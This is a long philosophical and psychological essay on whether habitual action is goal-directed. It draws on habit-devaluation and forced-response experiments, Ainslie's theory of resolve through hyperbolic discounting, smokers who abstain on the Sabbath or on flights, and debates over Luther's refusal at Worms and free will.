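The students saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second to earn coins. During training, each second with a press had a 60% chance of producing coins, while a second without a press produced nothing. In the test, pressing still paid 60% of the time, but not pressing paid 90% of the time. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second would earn about 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed would earn about 108. The students were not told in advance when the odds would change, so they had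 to work it out.

Over three days, each student practised one shape four times as much as another. In the first experiment, the students pressed in about 90% of the available seconds during training. In the test, this fell to 38% for the shape they had practised more and 36% for the other. Practice had no significant effect in this experiment or the other two.

In the first experiment, students seemed slightly slower to give up pressing for the more practised shape when the researchers looked only at the first shape each student was tested on. The researchers planned the third experiment to check this, with nearly three times as many people, and the difference disappeared.

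Some students kept pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still mistakenly thought that pressing produced the coins. Given that belief, pressing was a sensible way to pursue their goal.

Molinero and colleagues note that *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* also found that people did not become less sensitive to such changes over four days of training. But in that study the relationship between pressing and reward changed often, which may have kept people alert to it.

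### Answering before there is time to think

In all these tests, people could take their time. A practised response might come to mind immediately but be replaced by a better one before the person presses a key. To detect the practised response, an experimenter would have to get people to respond before they replace it.

A forced-response task lets the experimenter control how much time people have to choose a response. It fixes the moment at which they must answer and varies how long beforehand the stimulus appears. In an ordinary reaction-time test, by contrast, a careful person can wait until she is sure.

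Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Hardwick and colleagues (2019). People learned the correct responses to four stimuli, either in one session or over four days. The researchers then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. People who had practised for four days gave the old response by mistake more often than those who had practised for one session, but only when they had little time to prepare. According to Molinero and colleagues, the difference appeared when people had between 300 and 600 milliseconds.

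Suppose the old response is ready 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears and the new one is ready after 600. A woman who has to answer at 200 milliseconds can only guess. At 450 milliseconds she gives the old response, even though she knows the rule has changed, because it is the only one ready. At 800 milliseconds she gives the new response. If she could choose when to answer, she would probably wait until the new response was ready, and the experimenter would see no sign of the old one. In practice, both times vary from trial to trial, so the errors would rise and then fall gradually as the time allowed increased.

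The comparison between the two groups is essential because hurrying would make anyone less accurate but cannot explain why the group that had practised more made more of these particular mistakes.

Practised responses can also slow people down even when they answer correctly. In a study by Luque and colleagues, three days of training made people slower to switch to a new response when they had at most half a second to respond, but not when they had four seconds. Martínez-López and colleagues likewise found that people with more training took longer to produce the correct new response than people with less.

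Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of delay in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*. Participants had 600 milliseconds to choose which of two aliens to feed with a cookie. Feeding the right alien earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and feeding the other earned a coin worth 5. Over three days, some cookies appeared about three and a half times as often as others. The researchers then announced that one reward, such as gold, was now worth nothing, so participants should feed the gold-producing cookies to the other alien and take the coin.

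Compared with training, people lost more speed and accuracy on the cookies they had practised more. Michiels and colleagues take this as a sign that the old response interfered with the new one. However, they measured the loss against performance with the same cookie in training, where people were already about 45 milliseconds faster with the more practised cookies. If people took 400 milliseconds for a more practised cookie in training and 445 for a less practised one, and the new response took 500 for both, they would slow down by 100 and 55 milliseconds. The slowdown would be bigger for the more practised cookie even if the old response had not interfered.

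Michiels and colleagues reply that losing the benefit of practice is a drawback of habit. This is true in a sense, but it does not show that the old response competed with the new one. The errors in Hardwick's study are better evidence of competition, because participants gave the old response when they should have given a different one.

Time pressure doesn't always bring out habits either. At the end of de Wit's Amsterdam experiment, people saw images for just 800 milliseconds each and had to press only for the snack they preferred. They pressed about 22 times out of 27 for that snack and fewer than three times for the other. The three-day group did no worse than the one-day group.

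One possible reason is that 800 milliseconds was long enough for people to think. Another is that, as Du and Haith argued in 2025, choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than deciding whether to respond at all. In the snack and coin experiments, people only had to stop pressing, whereas in Hardwick's experiment they had to replace one response with another. If Du and Haith are right, a woman whose new lock turns the other way may often start turning the key the old way, but find it fairly easy not to lock the door when someone is still inside.

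Some researchers have found an effect of training without a forced-response task. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game that people played in their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, as in the original snack study. But the more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, although they had practised more and earned more rewards, so it seems that how people practise can matter as much as how often.

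*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an effect of extra training within a single session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants from the first version of the experiment and about 30% from the second, so it is unclear how widely the result applies. They have also not yet shown that the task predicts people's habits outside the laboratory.

### Are habits goal-driven after all?

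Kruglanski and Szumowska would say that goals drive practised key presses too. De Houwer claims only that researchers have often overlooked goals that could explain apparently habitual behaviour.

The snack studies give De Houwer's claim considerable support. Fewer people persisted when the reward cost them money, which ruled out motives such as saving a snack for later. In the coin experiments, those who persisted tended to have a false belief about what pressing did. In both cases, pressing that first looked like habit could well have been an ordinary attempt to get something.

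Wood and colleagues complained that nobody could disprove Kruglanski and Szumowska's theory, but Hardwick's experiment is at least some evidence against it. The woman who gives the old response when she has 450 milliseconds and the right one when she has 800 presumably wants to answer correctly both times, so a change in her goals cannot explain why she makes a mistake only when she has less time.

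Kruglanski and Szumowska could answer that her goal of being correct brings to mind the response that used to achieve it. This is plausible, since she probably would not press keys at all if she did not want to do well. But her goal explains only why she responds, not why she gives a response she knows is wrong. The mistaken response therefore does not meet Dickinson's belief criterion, even though she makes it in pursuit of a goal.

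A defender might say that the woman acts on her old belief because she hasn't yet had time to recall the new rule. But this "belief" comes to mind as soon as she sees the stimulus, gets stronger with practice, and has no effect if she waits a moment longer. That makes it hard to distinguish from a learned stimulus-response association. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an act counts as goal-driven merely because a goal helped to start it.

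### Prepared first, then replaced

The timing experiments suggest that people can still direct what they do after practising a response. The practised response is ready sooner, but they can usually replace it if they have time to prepare another. The new response may take over once it is ready, without any effort to suppress the old one, although researchers often say that people "override" the old response.

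A person can fail a devaluation test without having an unusually strong habit. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do worse on these tests, and de Wit and colleagues suggest that the main reason is weaker goal-directed control. In one study they cite, patients' failures were related to how well they knew what each response produced, not to how well they knew which response went with each stimulus. Two people could have equally strong habits, but only one might be able to think of a better response in time.

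Having time is not enough, however. The man who forgot the prescription had several seconds to turn right at the lights, far longer than anyone needs in Hardwick's task, but he never began to prepare the turn because he was not thinking about the pharmacy. In the experiments on switching responses, researchers tell people about the change and test them soon afterwards, so the new goal is fresh in their minds. These experiments show how quickly people can replace a practised response when they are trying to, but not how often they would think of doing so in everyday life.

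They also complicate Frankfurt's idea that people guide their movements as long as they can correct them. At 450 milliseconds the woman cannot yet choose the right response, although she could a moment later. She may still control her movement in other ways, for instance if she can press more gently or pull her finger back. Half a second can decide the outcome of a single key press, but locking a front door takes longer, so someone who starts to do it from habit will usually have time to stop if something reminds her of a reason to.

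## A smoker on a long flight: resolve, resolutions and habit

A flight attendant who smokes has hours to think about her next cigarette, whereas someone pressing a key may have only half a second to replace a practised response. On the ground she lights a cigarette with every coffee, but she may hardly miss smoking while she serves coffee across the Atlantic. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, flight attendants who never smoke during flights have no urge to smoke then, although they have strong urges at other times. He says the same of Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath. If he is right, people can go for hours without struggling against the urge for something they usually crave. Their calm might be a result of earlier struggles, or it might depend on a process that is still going on in them.

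### Craving on the Sabbath and in the air

Ainslie relies on two studies by Dar and colleagues. In the first, from 2005, 20 Orthodox Jewish heavy smokers reported on three days: a workday when they smoked as usual, a Sabbath, and a workday when they had to abstain for the study. After each day, they recalled how much they had craved cigarettes at several points in the previous 24 hours. They remembered less craving on the Sabbath than on either workday, including the one when they could smoke. They were also somewhat less irritable on the Sabbath and found it easier to abstain.

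These smokers' craving was lower, but not necessarily absent. *Can one puff really make an adolescent addicted to nicotine?*, a later review, describes them as reporting no craving on Saturday morning. But on all three occasions their craving was lower in the morning than on the evening before, despite a night without cigarettes, so looking only at Saturday morning understates their craving.

The workday without cigarettes is the most useful comparison because the smokers were short of nicotine on that day too, so a lack of nicotine cannot explain the difference. However, the Sabbath also takes away the office, the coffee break and the colleague with a lighter. Dar and colleagues concluded that habits, cues and expectations largely determine craving, which leaves open how much each matters. Their evidence comes from the memories of 20 people, and a devout smoker may remember the Sabbath as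 more peaceful than it was.

*Nicotine Addiction and Withdrawal among Orthodox Jews* (2017) found that Orthodox men who smoked reported little craving and few withdrawal symptoms over the 25 hours of the Sabbath. This is unlikely to be because they were less addicted, since the Orthodox and non-Orthodox men in the study were both strongly addicted and craved cigarettes equally after a weekday night without smoking.

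The study of flight attendants fits Ainslie's description less well. According to the same review, their craving depended more on the time left until landing than on the time since their last cigarette. So an attendant four hours into a five-hour flight would tend to crave a cigarette more than an attendant four hours into a twelve-hour flight. Evidently some of them did feel an urge to smoke during the flight, perhaps because they were looking forward to the cigarette they would be allowed after landing.

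An Orthodox Jew who doesn't smoke on the Sabbath is a better example of someone keeping a rule of his own than the flight attendant is. She may not need willpower, since she could lose her job for smoking on board, whereas he could light a cigarette alone in his flat without anyone knowing.

### Two ways to resist

Ainslie describes temptation as a conflict between a small reward soon and a larger one later. A woman who is trying to give up smoking wants healthy lungs when she wakes up, wants a cigarette when a friend offers her one, and an hour later wishes she had refused. Ainslie thinks she can resist in two ways, which he compares to the tactics of a politician with an unpopular proposal. The politician can attach it to a popular bill, or can hold the floor and keep opponents from speaking.

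Suppression, which corresponds to refusing to let the opponents speak, means blocking the impulse or turning attention away from it. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could eat one treat immediately or wait for a better reward. Those trying to wait avoided looking at the treat or thinking about its taste. Ainslie thinks people also use suppression when little tempts them. For example, a man who has decided to jump over a puddle has to ignore an itch, and any second thoughts, until he lands.

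Suppression is a poor way to give up smoking because it works only while the woman keeps it up. Once she asks herself whether it is worth the trouble, she is comparing the rewards again and may choose the cigarette. Suppression is also tiring, and Ainslie thinks it takes effort because it keeps the mind from wandering to more enjoyable things. He uses "effort" to mean the burden of the method of self-control itself, apart from the pleasure the person gives up.

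Resolve is like attaching the proposal to a popular bill. The woman treats this cigarette as a test case for all the others. One cigarette will do her very little harm, but smoking it will give her reason to expect that she will smoke the next one too, so she has to weigh the pleasure of one cigarette against her hopes of giving up.

### The arithmetic of a test case

Ainslie's explanation of why this works starts from the way delay reduces the value of a reward. Experiments with people and other animals suggest that value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. A simple version is

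value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a man can have a reward of 60 now or 100 tomorrow. The 100 is worth only 50 to him now, so he takes the 60. Three days earlier he would have preferred to wait, because the two rewards were then worth 15 (60/4) and 20 (100/5). His preference switches half a day before he can have the smaller reward.

Now suppose he faces this choice every three days, and thinks about the next four choices together.

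| Choice | 60 at once | 100 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| In 3 days | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| In 6 days | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| In 9 days | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| All four | 89.6 | 91.6 |

As a bundle, the later rewards are worth more than the smaller ones, 91.6 to 89.6. With only three choices, the smaller rewards would still have been worth more, 83.6 to 82.5.

Bundling helps only because the discounting is hyperbolic. If discounting were exponential, with each day's delay halving a reward's value, 60 now would again be worth more than 100 tomorrow, by 60 to 50. But the ratio would be the same in every later pair, and therefore in the total. This matters for the theory because exponential curves fit about half the participants better in some studies of how adults choose between sums of money. Ainslie suggests that these people were born impatient like everyone else and have learned to compensate.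 That may be true, but it makes his theory harder to test.

The man's third option is to take the 60 today, "just this once", and wait on the other three occasions. This is worth 101.6 (60 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1), more than either of the other plans. Considering the four choices together is therefore not enough to make him wait. He must also doubt that he can make an exception today and still wait on the other three occasions.

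Ainslie thinks this doubt comes from the way people predict their own behaviour. If giving in today would convince the man that he will always give in, he is choosing between a total of 89.6 for always giving in and 91.6 for always waiting. But that conviction has to be strong to make waiting worthwhile. Waiting today gives him 10 less than giving in, while waiting on all three later occasions gives him only about 12 more. If he expects either to wait on all three or to give in on all three, giving in today must lower his estimated chance of waiting later by at least 83 percentage points. With ten choices in the bundle, waiting on all the later ones gives him about 23 more, and a drop of 44 points is enough. The theory therefore works best for temptations that people expect to face many times, as smokers do.

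John Monterosso devised a thought experiment in which an angel tells a smoker that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she still has little reason to refuse, because one more cigarette will hardly hurt. Refusing seems worth the trouble only while she does not know whether she will smoke in future.

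Ainslie compares these choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that players can retaliate against a cheat, whereas nobody wants to retaliate against her own past self. Ainslie replies that a smoker doesn't have to retaliate, because if she smoked yesterday, she has less reason to believe that she will hold out tomorrow, and so less to gain by holding out today.

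A more worrying objection is that today's choice may only be a sign of what she will do later. If she is weak-willed, refusing one cigarette to reassure herself won't make her any stronger. But for Ainslie, a woman who expects to succeed has more reason to refuse the next cigarette, so by reassuring her, today's choice becomes partly a cause of what she does later.

There is little direct evidence that people reason this way. In laboratory experiments, choosing between bundles has made people more patient, but not dramatically. In one economics experiment, 200 adults predicted how much of a boring task they would do on two occasions a week apart, and showed little awareness that the first would help predict the second. Ainslie points out that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their predictions as resolutions.

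Relapse provides better support, because drinkers, dieters and smokers who give in after a period of success often lose confidence that they can resist the next temptation. Ainslie also cites an experiment in which people felt cravings when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had. This shows that beliefs can affect craving, but the belief might simply remind people of drinking, without changing what they expect of themselves.

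On Ainslie's theory, past effort leaves the woman with a record of success, which she can use as evidence about what she will do next. This differs from the stored effects of practice because it influences her through what she now believes. A person's record can also work against them. In another of Ainslie's examples, a student tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. To protect her confidence in other situations, she may decide that she is someone who can't talk in class, and stop trying.

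### How many lapses it takes to break a habit

Ainslie thinks good habits are a form of willpower, though psychologists often recommend them as an alternative to it. He distinguishes them from routine habits, such as dressing in a certain order, which merely save attention. A man isn't tempted to dress in a different order, and he can easily change the order if he has a reason to. Going for a run every morning takes willpower if he would often rather stay in bed.

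Ainslie's test for a good habit is whether a few lapses without an excuse would break it. If the man stays in because of a storm, his habit should be as strong as ever the next day. If he stays in a few times because he doesn't feel like running, he will soon run only when he is in the mood, even if he has run hundreds of times before. So the habit depends more on how rarely he lapses than on how often he has run. Another sign is the rush of pleasure he feels when he sees the storm, which he wouldn't feel if he simply preferred to run.

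This differs from a habit that grows through repetition alone, like the rat's in the model that leaves out reward. With the learning rate used earlier, one missed run would lower the strength of such a habit from 0.995 to about 0.90, whatever the reason for missing it, whereas Ainslie predicts that the reason matters a great deal.

Researchers could test this by comparing runners who miss a day because of the weather with runners who miss one because they can't be bothered. Ainslie relies instead on common experience and on the Victorian philosopher Alexander Bain, who thought that one defeat could undo many victories. The comparison would not be conclusive, though, because runners who can't be bothered may already be losing interest in running. The missed day would then be a sign that the habit was failing, not the cause.

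The test can classify the same behaviour differently in different people. On an ordinary evening, a recovering alcoholic and someone who has never been tempted to drink too much both drink orange juice without thinking about it. The person who was never tempted may stay sober by routine, while the recovering alcoholic's sobriety may be a good habit that she could lose after a single drink.

### Does resolve always take effort?

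Ainslie believes that resolve takes effort when a person has a plausible excuse to give in, such as a birthday, but is effortless when she is sure she won't. Massin and Gauchot (2021) disagree in *Resolve is always effortful*. They argue that people use willpower to resist temptation, so a flight attendant with no urge to smoke is not using any. It would be irrational for her to bargain with herself over a cigarette she does not want. If she has a slight urge, she may need resolve, but she will then also need to make a slight effort.

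They also argue more generally that resolve always takes effort. To resolve not to smoke, the attendant has to see this cigarette as one instance of a pattern. That takes abstract thought, which always has some mental cost, and Ainslie himself defines effort as the cost of using a method of self-control.

Massin and Gauchot conclude that the effortless cases are habits left by earlier resolve. They point out that Ainslie uses the person who never thinks of smoking on a flight as an example of both effortless resolve and routine habit. The example can't be both, because he regards resolve as a mechanism and habit as its result. They also deny that good habits are a form of willpower. A good habit may need resolve to rescue it when temptation returns, but that doesn't make the habit itself a form of willpower.

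Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, answers that abstract thought often takes very little effort. He adds that whether to keep using the word "resolve" after resolve has succeeded is a question of usage that could be argued either way.

Ordinary usage seems to favour Massin and Gauchot. Bahorsky (2022), in *How Important Is Willpower to Breaking Your Bad Habits?*, describes experiments by the philosopher Zachary Irving and colleagues, who asked people to judge how much self-control various characters had shown. Some characters resisted temptation and others planned ahead to avoid it, for example by deleting Facebook from their phones. Only the characters' use of willpower affected these judgements. People counted deleting Facebook as self-control because it takes willpower. Irving compares such planning to a lever, which multiplies a person's strength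 but is no use without any. The results show what people mean by self-control, but they don't explain why the flight attendant isn't craving a cigarette.

The dispute is partly about words, since both sides agree that effort came first and that little of it remains. But what keeps the craving away now is a factual question. Suppose the airline opened a smoking cabin. If the attendant wanted a cigarette as soon as she heard about it, her certainty that she couldn't smoke must have been suppressing the craving without any effort from her. If she kept serving coffee and felt no different, her routine would be the better explanation.

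The study of flight attendants suggests that an attendant's certainty that she can't smoke helps keep her craving low. The coffee and the uniform are the same an hour before landing as they were in mid-flight, and the main difference is how soon she can smoke. Her certainty comes largely from the airline's ban, but the Orthodox smoker's comes from his own commitment to the Sabbath. If certainty also keeps his craving low, that commitment is affecting him now, much as Mele thinks an intention keeps Al coasting even when Al has nothing to do.

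The Orthodox smoker also shows the limits of Massin and Gauchot's general argument. He may once have had to work out that a single cigarette would put his whole observance at risk, but he need not work it out again every Saturday. They could reply that he is then no longer using resolve, and perhaps they would be right about the word. Even so, his calm would depend on what he still believes, not only on a habit his earlier effort produced.

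Ainslie suggests scanning the brains of people who keep a rule only on certain days, such as people who don't eat meat on Fridays. He also mentions observant Jews on the Sabbath, though they could hardly enter a scanner that day. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, becomes more active when people suppress an urge, and he expects less activity there when they rely on resolve. Low activity would show that they weren't suppressing much, but it wouldn't settle his dispute with Massin and Gauchot, who would expect the same in people acting from habit.

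### Why self-controlled people seem to struggle less

People who score high on self-control questionnaires report having fewer troublesome desires and resisting temptation less often. Galla and Duckworth (2015), in *More than Resisting Temptation*, proposed that they rely on good habits instead. In six studies with 2,274 participants in total, people with more self-control tended to have stronger habits, and these habits statistically accounted for at least part of the link between self-control and success.

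In one of the studies, teenagers went on a five-day meditation retreat. Those who had more self-control beforehand had stronger meditation habits three months later, and these habits explained why they were better at meeting their meditation goals. In another, study habits linked self-control to homework, grades and whether students stayed at college through their first year. According to *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?*, Galla and Duckworth also found this pattern for healthy eating, exercise and sleep. They suggested that self-controlled people remove obstacles and arrange their lives so they can repeat the same behaviour in stable circumstances.

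Other studies support the link. Adriaanse and colleagues (2014), in *Effortless inhibition*, found that students with more self-control ate fewer unhealthy snacks, and that their weaker habits of eating such snacks statistically explained the difference. *Self-control Predicts Exercise Behavior by Force of Habit* reports a similar result for exercise.

None of these studies assigned people to have more or less self-control, so something else could explain why self-control goes with good habits. For example, self-controlled people may care more about their health, and *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?* includes attitudes among the other possible explanations. The order of events is often unclear too. *How autonomous motivation predicts college students' academic performance* measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether self-control or good learning habits came first.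 The meditation study is stronger in this respect because it measured self-control before the retreat.

*App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* followed people who were using an app to build a new study habit. After accounting for the strength of their existing study habits, the researchers found that self-control had no direct effect on how automatic the new habit became. Nor was self-control related to the problems people had with motivation while studying. The researchers suggest that people with more self-control already have parts of older habits they can reuse, and that these products of past self-control may help them more than the ability to resist impulses does.

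Inzlicht and Friese (2021), in *Willpower is overrated*, doubt how useful it is to resist temptation. They accept that people who resist a temptation do better than people who don't, but in some studies of daily life, resistance succeeded less than half the time. They attribute successful people's achievements to routines and good habits. Ainslie replies that successful resolve produces those routines.

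The studies of habit cannot settle whether past effort or present direction drives routine action. They show that people with good self-control have habits that feel automatic, but an Orthodox Jewish smoker's abstinence on the Sabbath may feel automatic too, even if it depends on his commitment. To find out whether resolve still supports a student's homework routine, researchers would need to see what happens when she skips an evening without an excuse.

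### Decisions that last

On Tuesday, a woman who decided on Monday never to smoke again has only her decision to rely on, with no habit of refusing cigarettes and no record of success. Bratman's theory of planning explains why that decision might be enough to settle what she does, at least for a while. People have too little time to work out everything afresh, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday can book a hotel and arrange to meet a friend there, but only if she doesn't reopen the question every morning. An intention is therefore of little use if people readily reconsider it.

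Bratman thought that people's habits, rather than a decision, usually determine when they reconsider a plan. The woman reconsiders her trip if the friend falls ill, but not if she sees an advertisement for Rome. On his view, she can reasonably keep to the plan without thinking about it if these habits generally serve her well.

Temptation is harder to deal with, because a smoker who reconsiders may sincerely conclude that she should smoke. Bratman later allowed people to rethink a resolution under temptation, but he gave weight to whether they would regret abandoning it. Other philosophers hold that a rational person keeps to a reasonable plan unless she learns something unexpected that would have counted against making it. A craving on Tuesday doesn't qualify, since the smoker knew on Monday that she would have cravings. A runner who twists his ankle does have a good reason to rethink his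 plan.

Richard Holton builds his account of willpower on this resistance to reconsideration. He describes resolutions as intentions that people form to defeat the contrary desires they expect to have. For Holton, weakness of will means giving up a resolution too readily, whereas akrasia means acting against one's best judgement. A smoker who thinks she ought to stop but has never resolved to is akratic when she smokes, but not weak-willed. If she resolves to stop and a craving then leads her to judge that smoking one cigarette would be best, she may be weak-willed without being akratic, because she is acting on her judgement at the time.

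Since temptation can corrupt her judgement in this way, Holton thinks she should keep the resolution by not reopening the question. Ainslie regards this as a sophisticated form of suppression. The strategy depends on noticing dangerous thoughts early and avoiding them, so he compares it to Ignatius of Loyola's advice not even to imagine sinful acts.

On Ainslie's theory, a woman whose friend is offering her a cigarette should think about everything she stands to lose by smoking. On Holton's, it is risky for her to reconsider whether to smoke, but she can remind herself of her resolution and her reasons for it as long as she doesn't start deciding again. The two theories therefore differ less in practice than they seem to, though she may find it hard to recall her reasons without reopening the decision.

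Holton also compared willpower to a muscle that tires with use, drawing on experiments by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues. That evidence now looks weak. Later studies that corrected for bias found that using self-control tired it little or not at all, and people who merely expected a demanding task lost as much self-control as people who had just done one. Without the muscle comparison, Holton can still say that people keep resolutions by not reconsidering them, but he needs another explanation of why this is sometimes so hard.

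A decision can also work by leaving the next step to a cue. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an if–then plan an implementation intention. An example is "if someone offers me a cigarette, I'll ask for a mint". He thinks making the plan links the situation to the response, so the woman can respond automatically without any practice. Ainslie suggests that such a precise plan may work by making the choice a clearer test case. If she has promised herself to ask for a mint and doesn't, she can hardly pretend she didn't notice.

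### Is declining to reconsider a form of control?

Suppose the woman has stopped smoking and is on a long flight as a passenger. For the first three hours she reads a novel and doesn't think about cigarettes. Her decision still stands, but she does nothing to maintain it. In the fourth hour she sees a film character light a cigarette, starts to consider buying a packet at the airport, and deliberately goes back to her novel.

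Going back to the novel is an example of present direction. She notices where her thoughts are heading and changes their course, which should meet even Hendrickx's requirement of an actual influence on what happens. The first three hours are more like coasting downhill. A follower of Frankfurt could say she was guiding her behaviour during them if she was ready to deal with the thought of smoking when it came. Mele would ask whether her intention not to smoke was sustaining anything. It probably wasn't when she had no cigarettes and no thought of them, but it may make her return to the novel.

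The smoker's control also depends on what she would do if she had a good reason to reconsider. A runner who goes out on a twisted ankle because he has resolved to run every day is not in better control than one who stays at home. To be in control of a resolution, a person must be able to tell a good reason to reconsider it from an excuse. But if she examined every possible reason, she would be reconsidering all the time, so something has to sort the reasons before she deliberates. Bratman thinks habit does this, and if he is right, the habit must be fairly good at separating good reasons from excuses.

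In his master's thesis, *Habits and Akrasia*, Staykov (2023) objects that Holton relies on the view that habits are mindless. Holton attributes the reopening of resolutions to a "habit of reconsideration", and according to Staykov, he uses this habit's supposed mindlessness to explain why weakness of will is irrational. Staykov thinks that habitual actions can be intentional, and that reconsidering a resolution is itself an action. If the smoker judges that she shouldn't reopen the question and does so anyway, she is acting against her better judgement, so her weakness of will would be a case of akrasia after all.

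Holton can reply, fairly convincingly, that a habit of reopening resolutions at every craving is unreasonable because it leads people to abandon plans they had good reason to keep. This reply doesn't require the habit to be mindless, and Owens similarly says that people can judge whether a habit is a good one to have. A smoker may also find herself reconsidering without first judging that she shouldn't. Staykov's objection is more damaging if Holton needs a sharp line between habit and intelligent control, because a good habit of not reconsidering has to respond to reasons.

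Staykov himself sees akrasia as a conflict between habits. The smoker has a habit of lighting up in certain situations, and her decision to stop came from another habit, that of deliberating and planning. This account fits someone who has smoked with her coffee for twenty years and is now trying to drink it without a cigarette. It is less helpful if she refuses a cigarette on the first evening and accepts one on the fourth. She had both habits on both evenings, so something else must explain why she kept to her decision only on the first.

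## Luther's refusal: acting from a character already formed

The smoker who refused a cigarette on the first evening could have accepted it, as she did on the fourth. Martin Luther said he had no such choice. In April 1521, an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire at Worms ordered him to take back his writings against the Church. He asked for a day to think, then refused. An early printed version of his speech includes the words "Here I stand, I can do no other," but the notes people took at the time do not, so he may not have said them. According to those notes, he did say that he could not and would not recant, because his conscience was captive to the word of God.

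Philosophers usually suppose that Luther was right about himself and, given his character, could not have recanted. Yet nobody thinks his refusal merely happened to him, like a sneeze. People admire or condemn him for it, and many would say it was more his own than most of what he did. That might be because he had made himself into a man who could not recant, or because, when he refused, he understood what he was doing and why.

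### How acts form a character

Aristotle thought that people acquire their characters largely by acting. In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. Nature gives them a capacity for virtue, but practice has to develop it. A stone has no capacity to rise, so nobody could train it to do so by throwing it into the air ten thousand times.

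This looks circular, since someone who does just acts would seem to be just already. *Habits, Identification and Forms of Life* (Rueda Garrido, 2021) explains Aristotle's answer. A learner can do what a just person does, but doing it as a just person would takes knowledge, choice and a settled character, so for Aristotle a virtuous habit is more than repetition. A boy who returns a purse because his father is watching does the same thing as an honest man, but he is not yet honest.

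In Book III, Aristotle compares forming a character to throwing a stone. The thrower cannot call the stone back, but it was up to him whether to throw it. An unjust man could once have avoided becoming unjust, even if he cannot now become just merely by wishing to. Aristotle therefore holds him responsible for what he has become. He notes that lawmakers double the penalty if the offender was drunk, because the man could have stayed sober.

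The comparison with a stone in flight leaves out how a formed character continues to shape what a person does. The stone is affected only by gravity and the air, whereas Luther listened to the questions, thought about them overnight and composed an answer. Aristotle also thought that people control their acts from beginning to end but their characters only at the beginning, because a character, like an illness, develops too gradually for them to notice each step.

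### Kane's self-forming actions

In 1984, Daniel Dennett used Luther's refusal to defend compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Timpe, 2018) quotes his remark that whatever Luther was doing, "he was not trying to duck responsibility". If Luther was responsible although he could not have done otherwise, then responsibility does not require the power to do otherwise, and determinism does not threaten responsibility by removing that power.

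Robert Kane replies in his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues. Kane is a libertarian about free will, meaning he thinks people have free will and couldn't have it if determinism were true. He nevertheless accepts that Luther may have refused of his own free will even if his character and motives determined the refusal, provided he was responsible for having them. On Kane's principle of ultimate responsibility, people are ultimately responsible for an act only if they are at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for it.

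This principle could lead to a regress. If Luther's character in 1521 was sufficient for his refusal, he must have helped to form that character by earlier choices. If an earlier character was sufficient for those choices, he must have helped to form that one too, and so on back to his infancy, when he could not have formed anything. Kane concludes that some of the choices must have had no sufficient cause. He calls them self-forming actions, and he thinks Luther's years of inner struggle probably included some.

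A self-forming action must be more than undetermined. Kane imagines an assassin who aims at a prime minister but kills an aide because of a random twitch in his arm. The assassin could have hit the prime minister, but he did not freely choose to miss. If instead his conscience troubles him just before he fires, he has reasons to shoot and reasons not to, and he doesn't settle which matter more to him until he decides. Either way, he will act voluntarily, on purpose and for a reason. Kane says such a choice sets the will, whereas Luther at Worms acted from a will that earlier choices had already set.

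Many philosophers object that an undetermined choice would be a matter of luck. Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, answers with the example of John, who is thinking of stealing from a church poor box. John badly needs the money, but he knows that other poor people need it too. At some point his reasons incline him to steal, and he makes an effort to choose to. This conflict creates some indeterminacy in his brain, so the effort may fail. If it succeeds, he has chosen to steal, for his own reasons and in spite of the indeterminacy. If it fails, he has not yet made any choice, even to be honest, and he may go on thinking. In earlier writings, Kane had John making efforts towards both choices at once, but he has since dropped that idea.

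The revised account explains why a successful choice would be John's achievement and not an accident, but it does not get rid of luck. Two Johns could be exactly alike up to the moment of choice, yet one succeeds in choosing to steal while the other fails, thinks again and walks away. Nothing about them beforehand explains the difference, although one of them may now be on his way to becoming a thief. Kane also admits that we can learn only from science whether brains contain the right kind of indeterminacy.

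A compatibilist could accept that Luther's character had to come from free choices but deny that those choices had to be undetermined. The philosopher Neil Campbell instead questions Kane's division between self-forming actions and acts that a person's character determines. He argues that many acts that seem to follow from character may be undetermined without the agent noticing. It would then be hard to say when anyone's character had finished forming. If Luther spent the night before his refusal torn over what to do, even his refusal at Worms may have been a self-forming action.

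### Answering to reasons

Dennett explains the refusal without going back to Luther's youth. He says he could not torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, because he sees clearly what it would involve and his powers of reasoning are intact. This inability is a sign that he is in control. On this view, when Luther said "I can do no other," he was reporting what his reasons required, and he was free because he acted on them.

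According to the notes taken at Worms, Luther said he would change his mind if Scripture or plain reason showed him to be wrong, which supports this reading. A man with a compulsion to refuse would have refused whatever anyone showed him. As in an outcome devaluation experiment, one could distinguish the two cases by changing what the behaviour depends on and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Nobody tested Luther this way, and he was so certain that he might not have recognised a good argument against him. But if he would have recognised one, then present direction still had a role. His character determined which considerations would move him, but he had to judge whether they applied.

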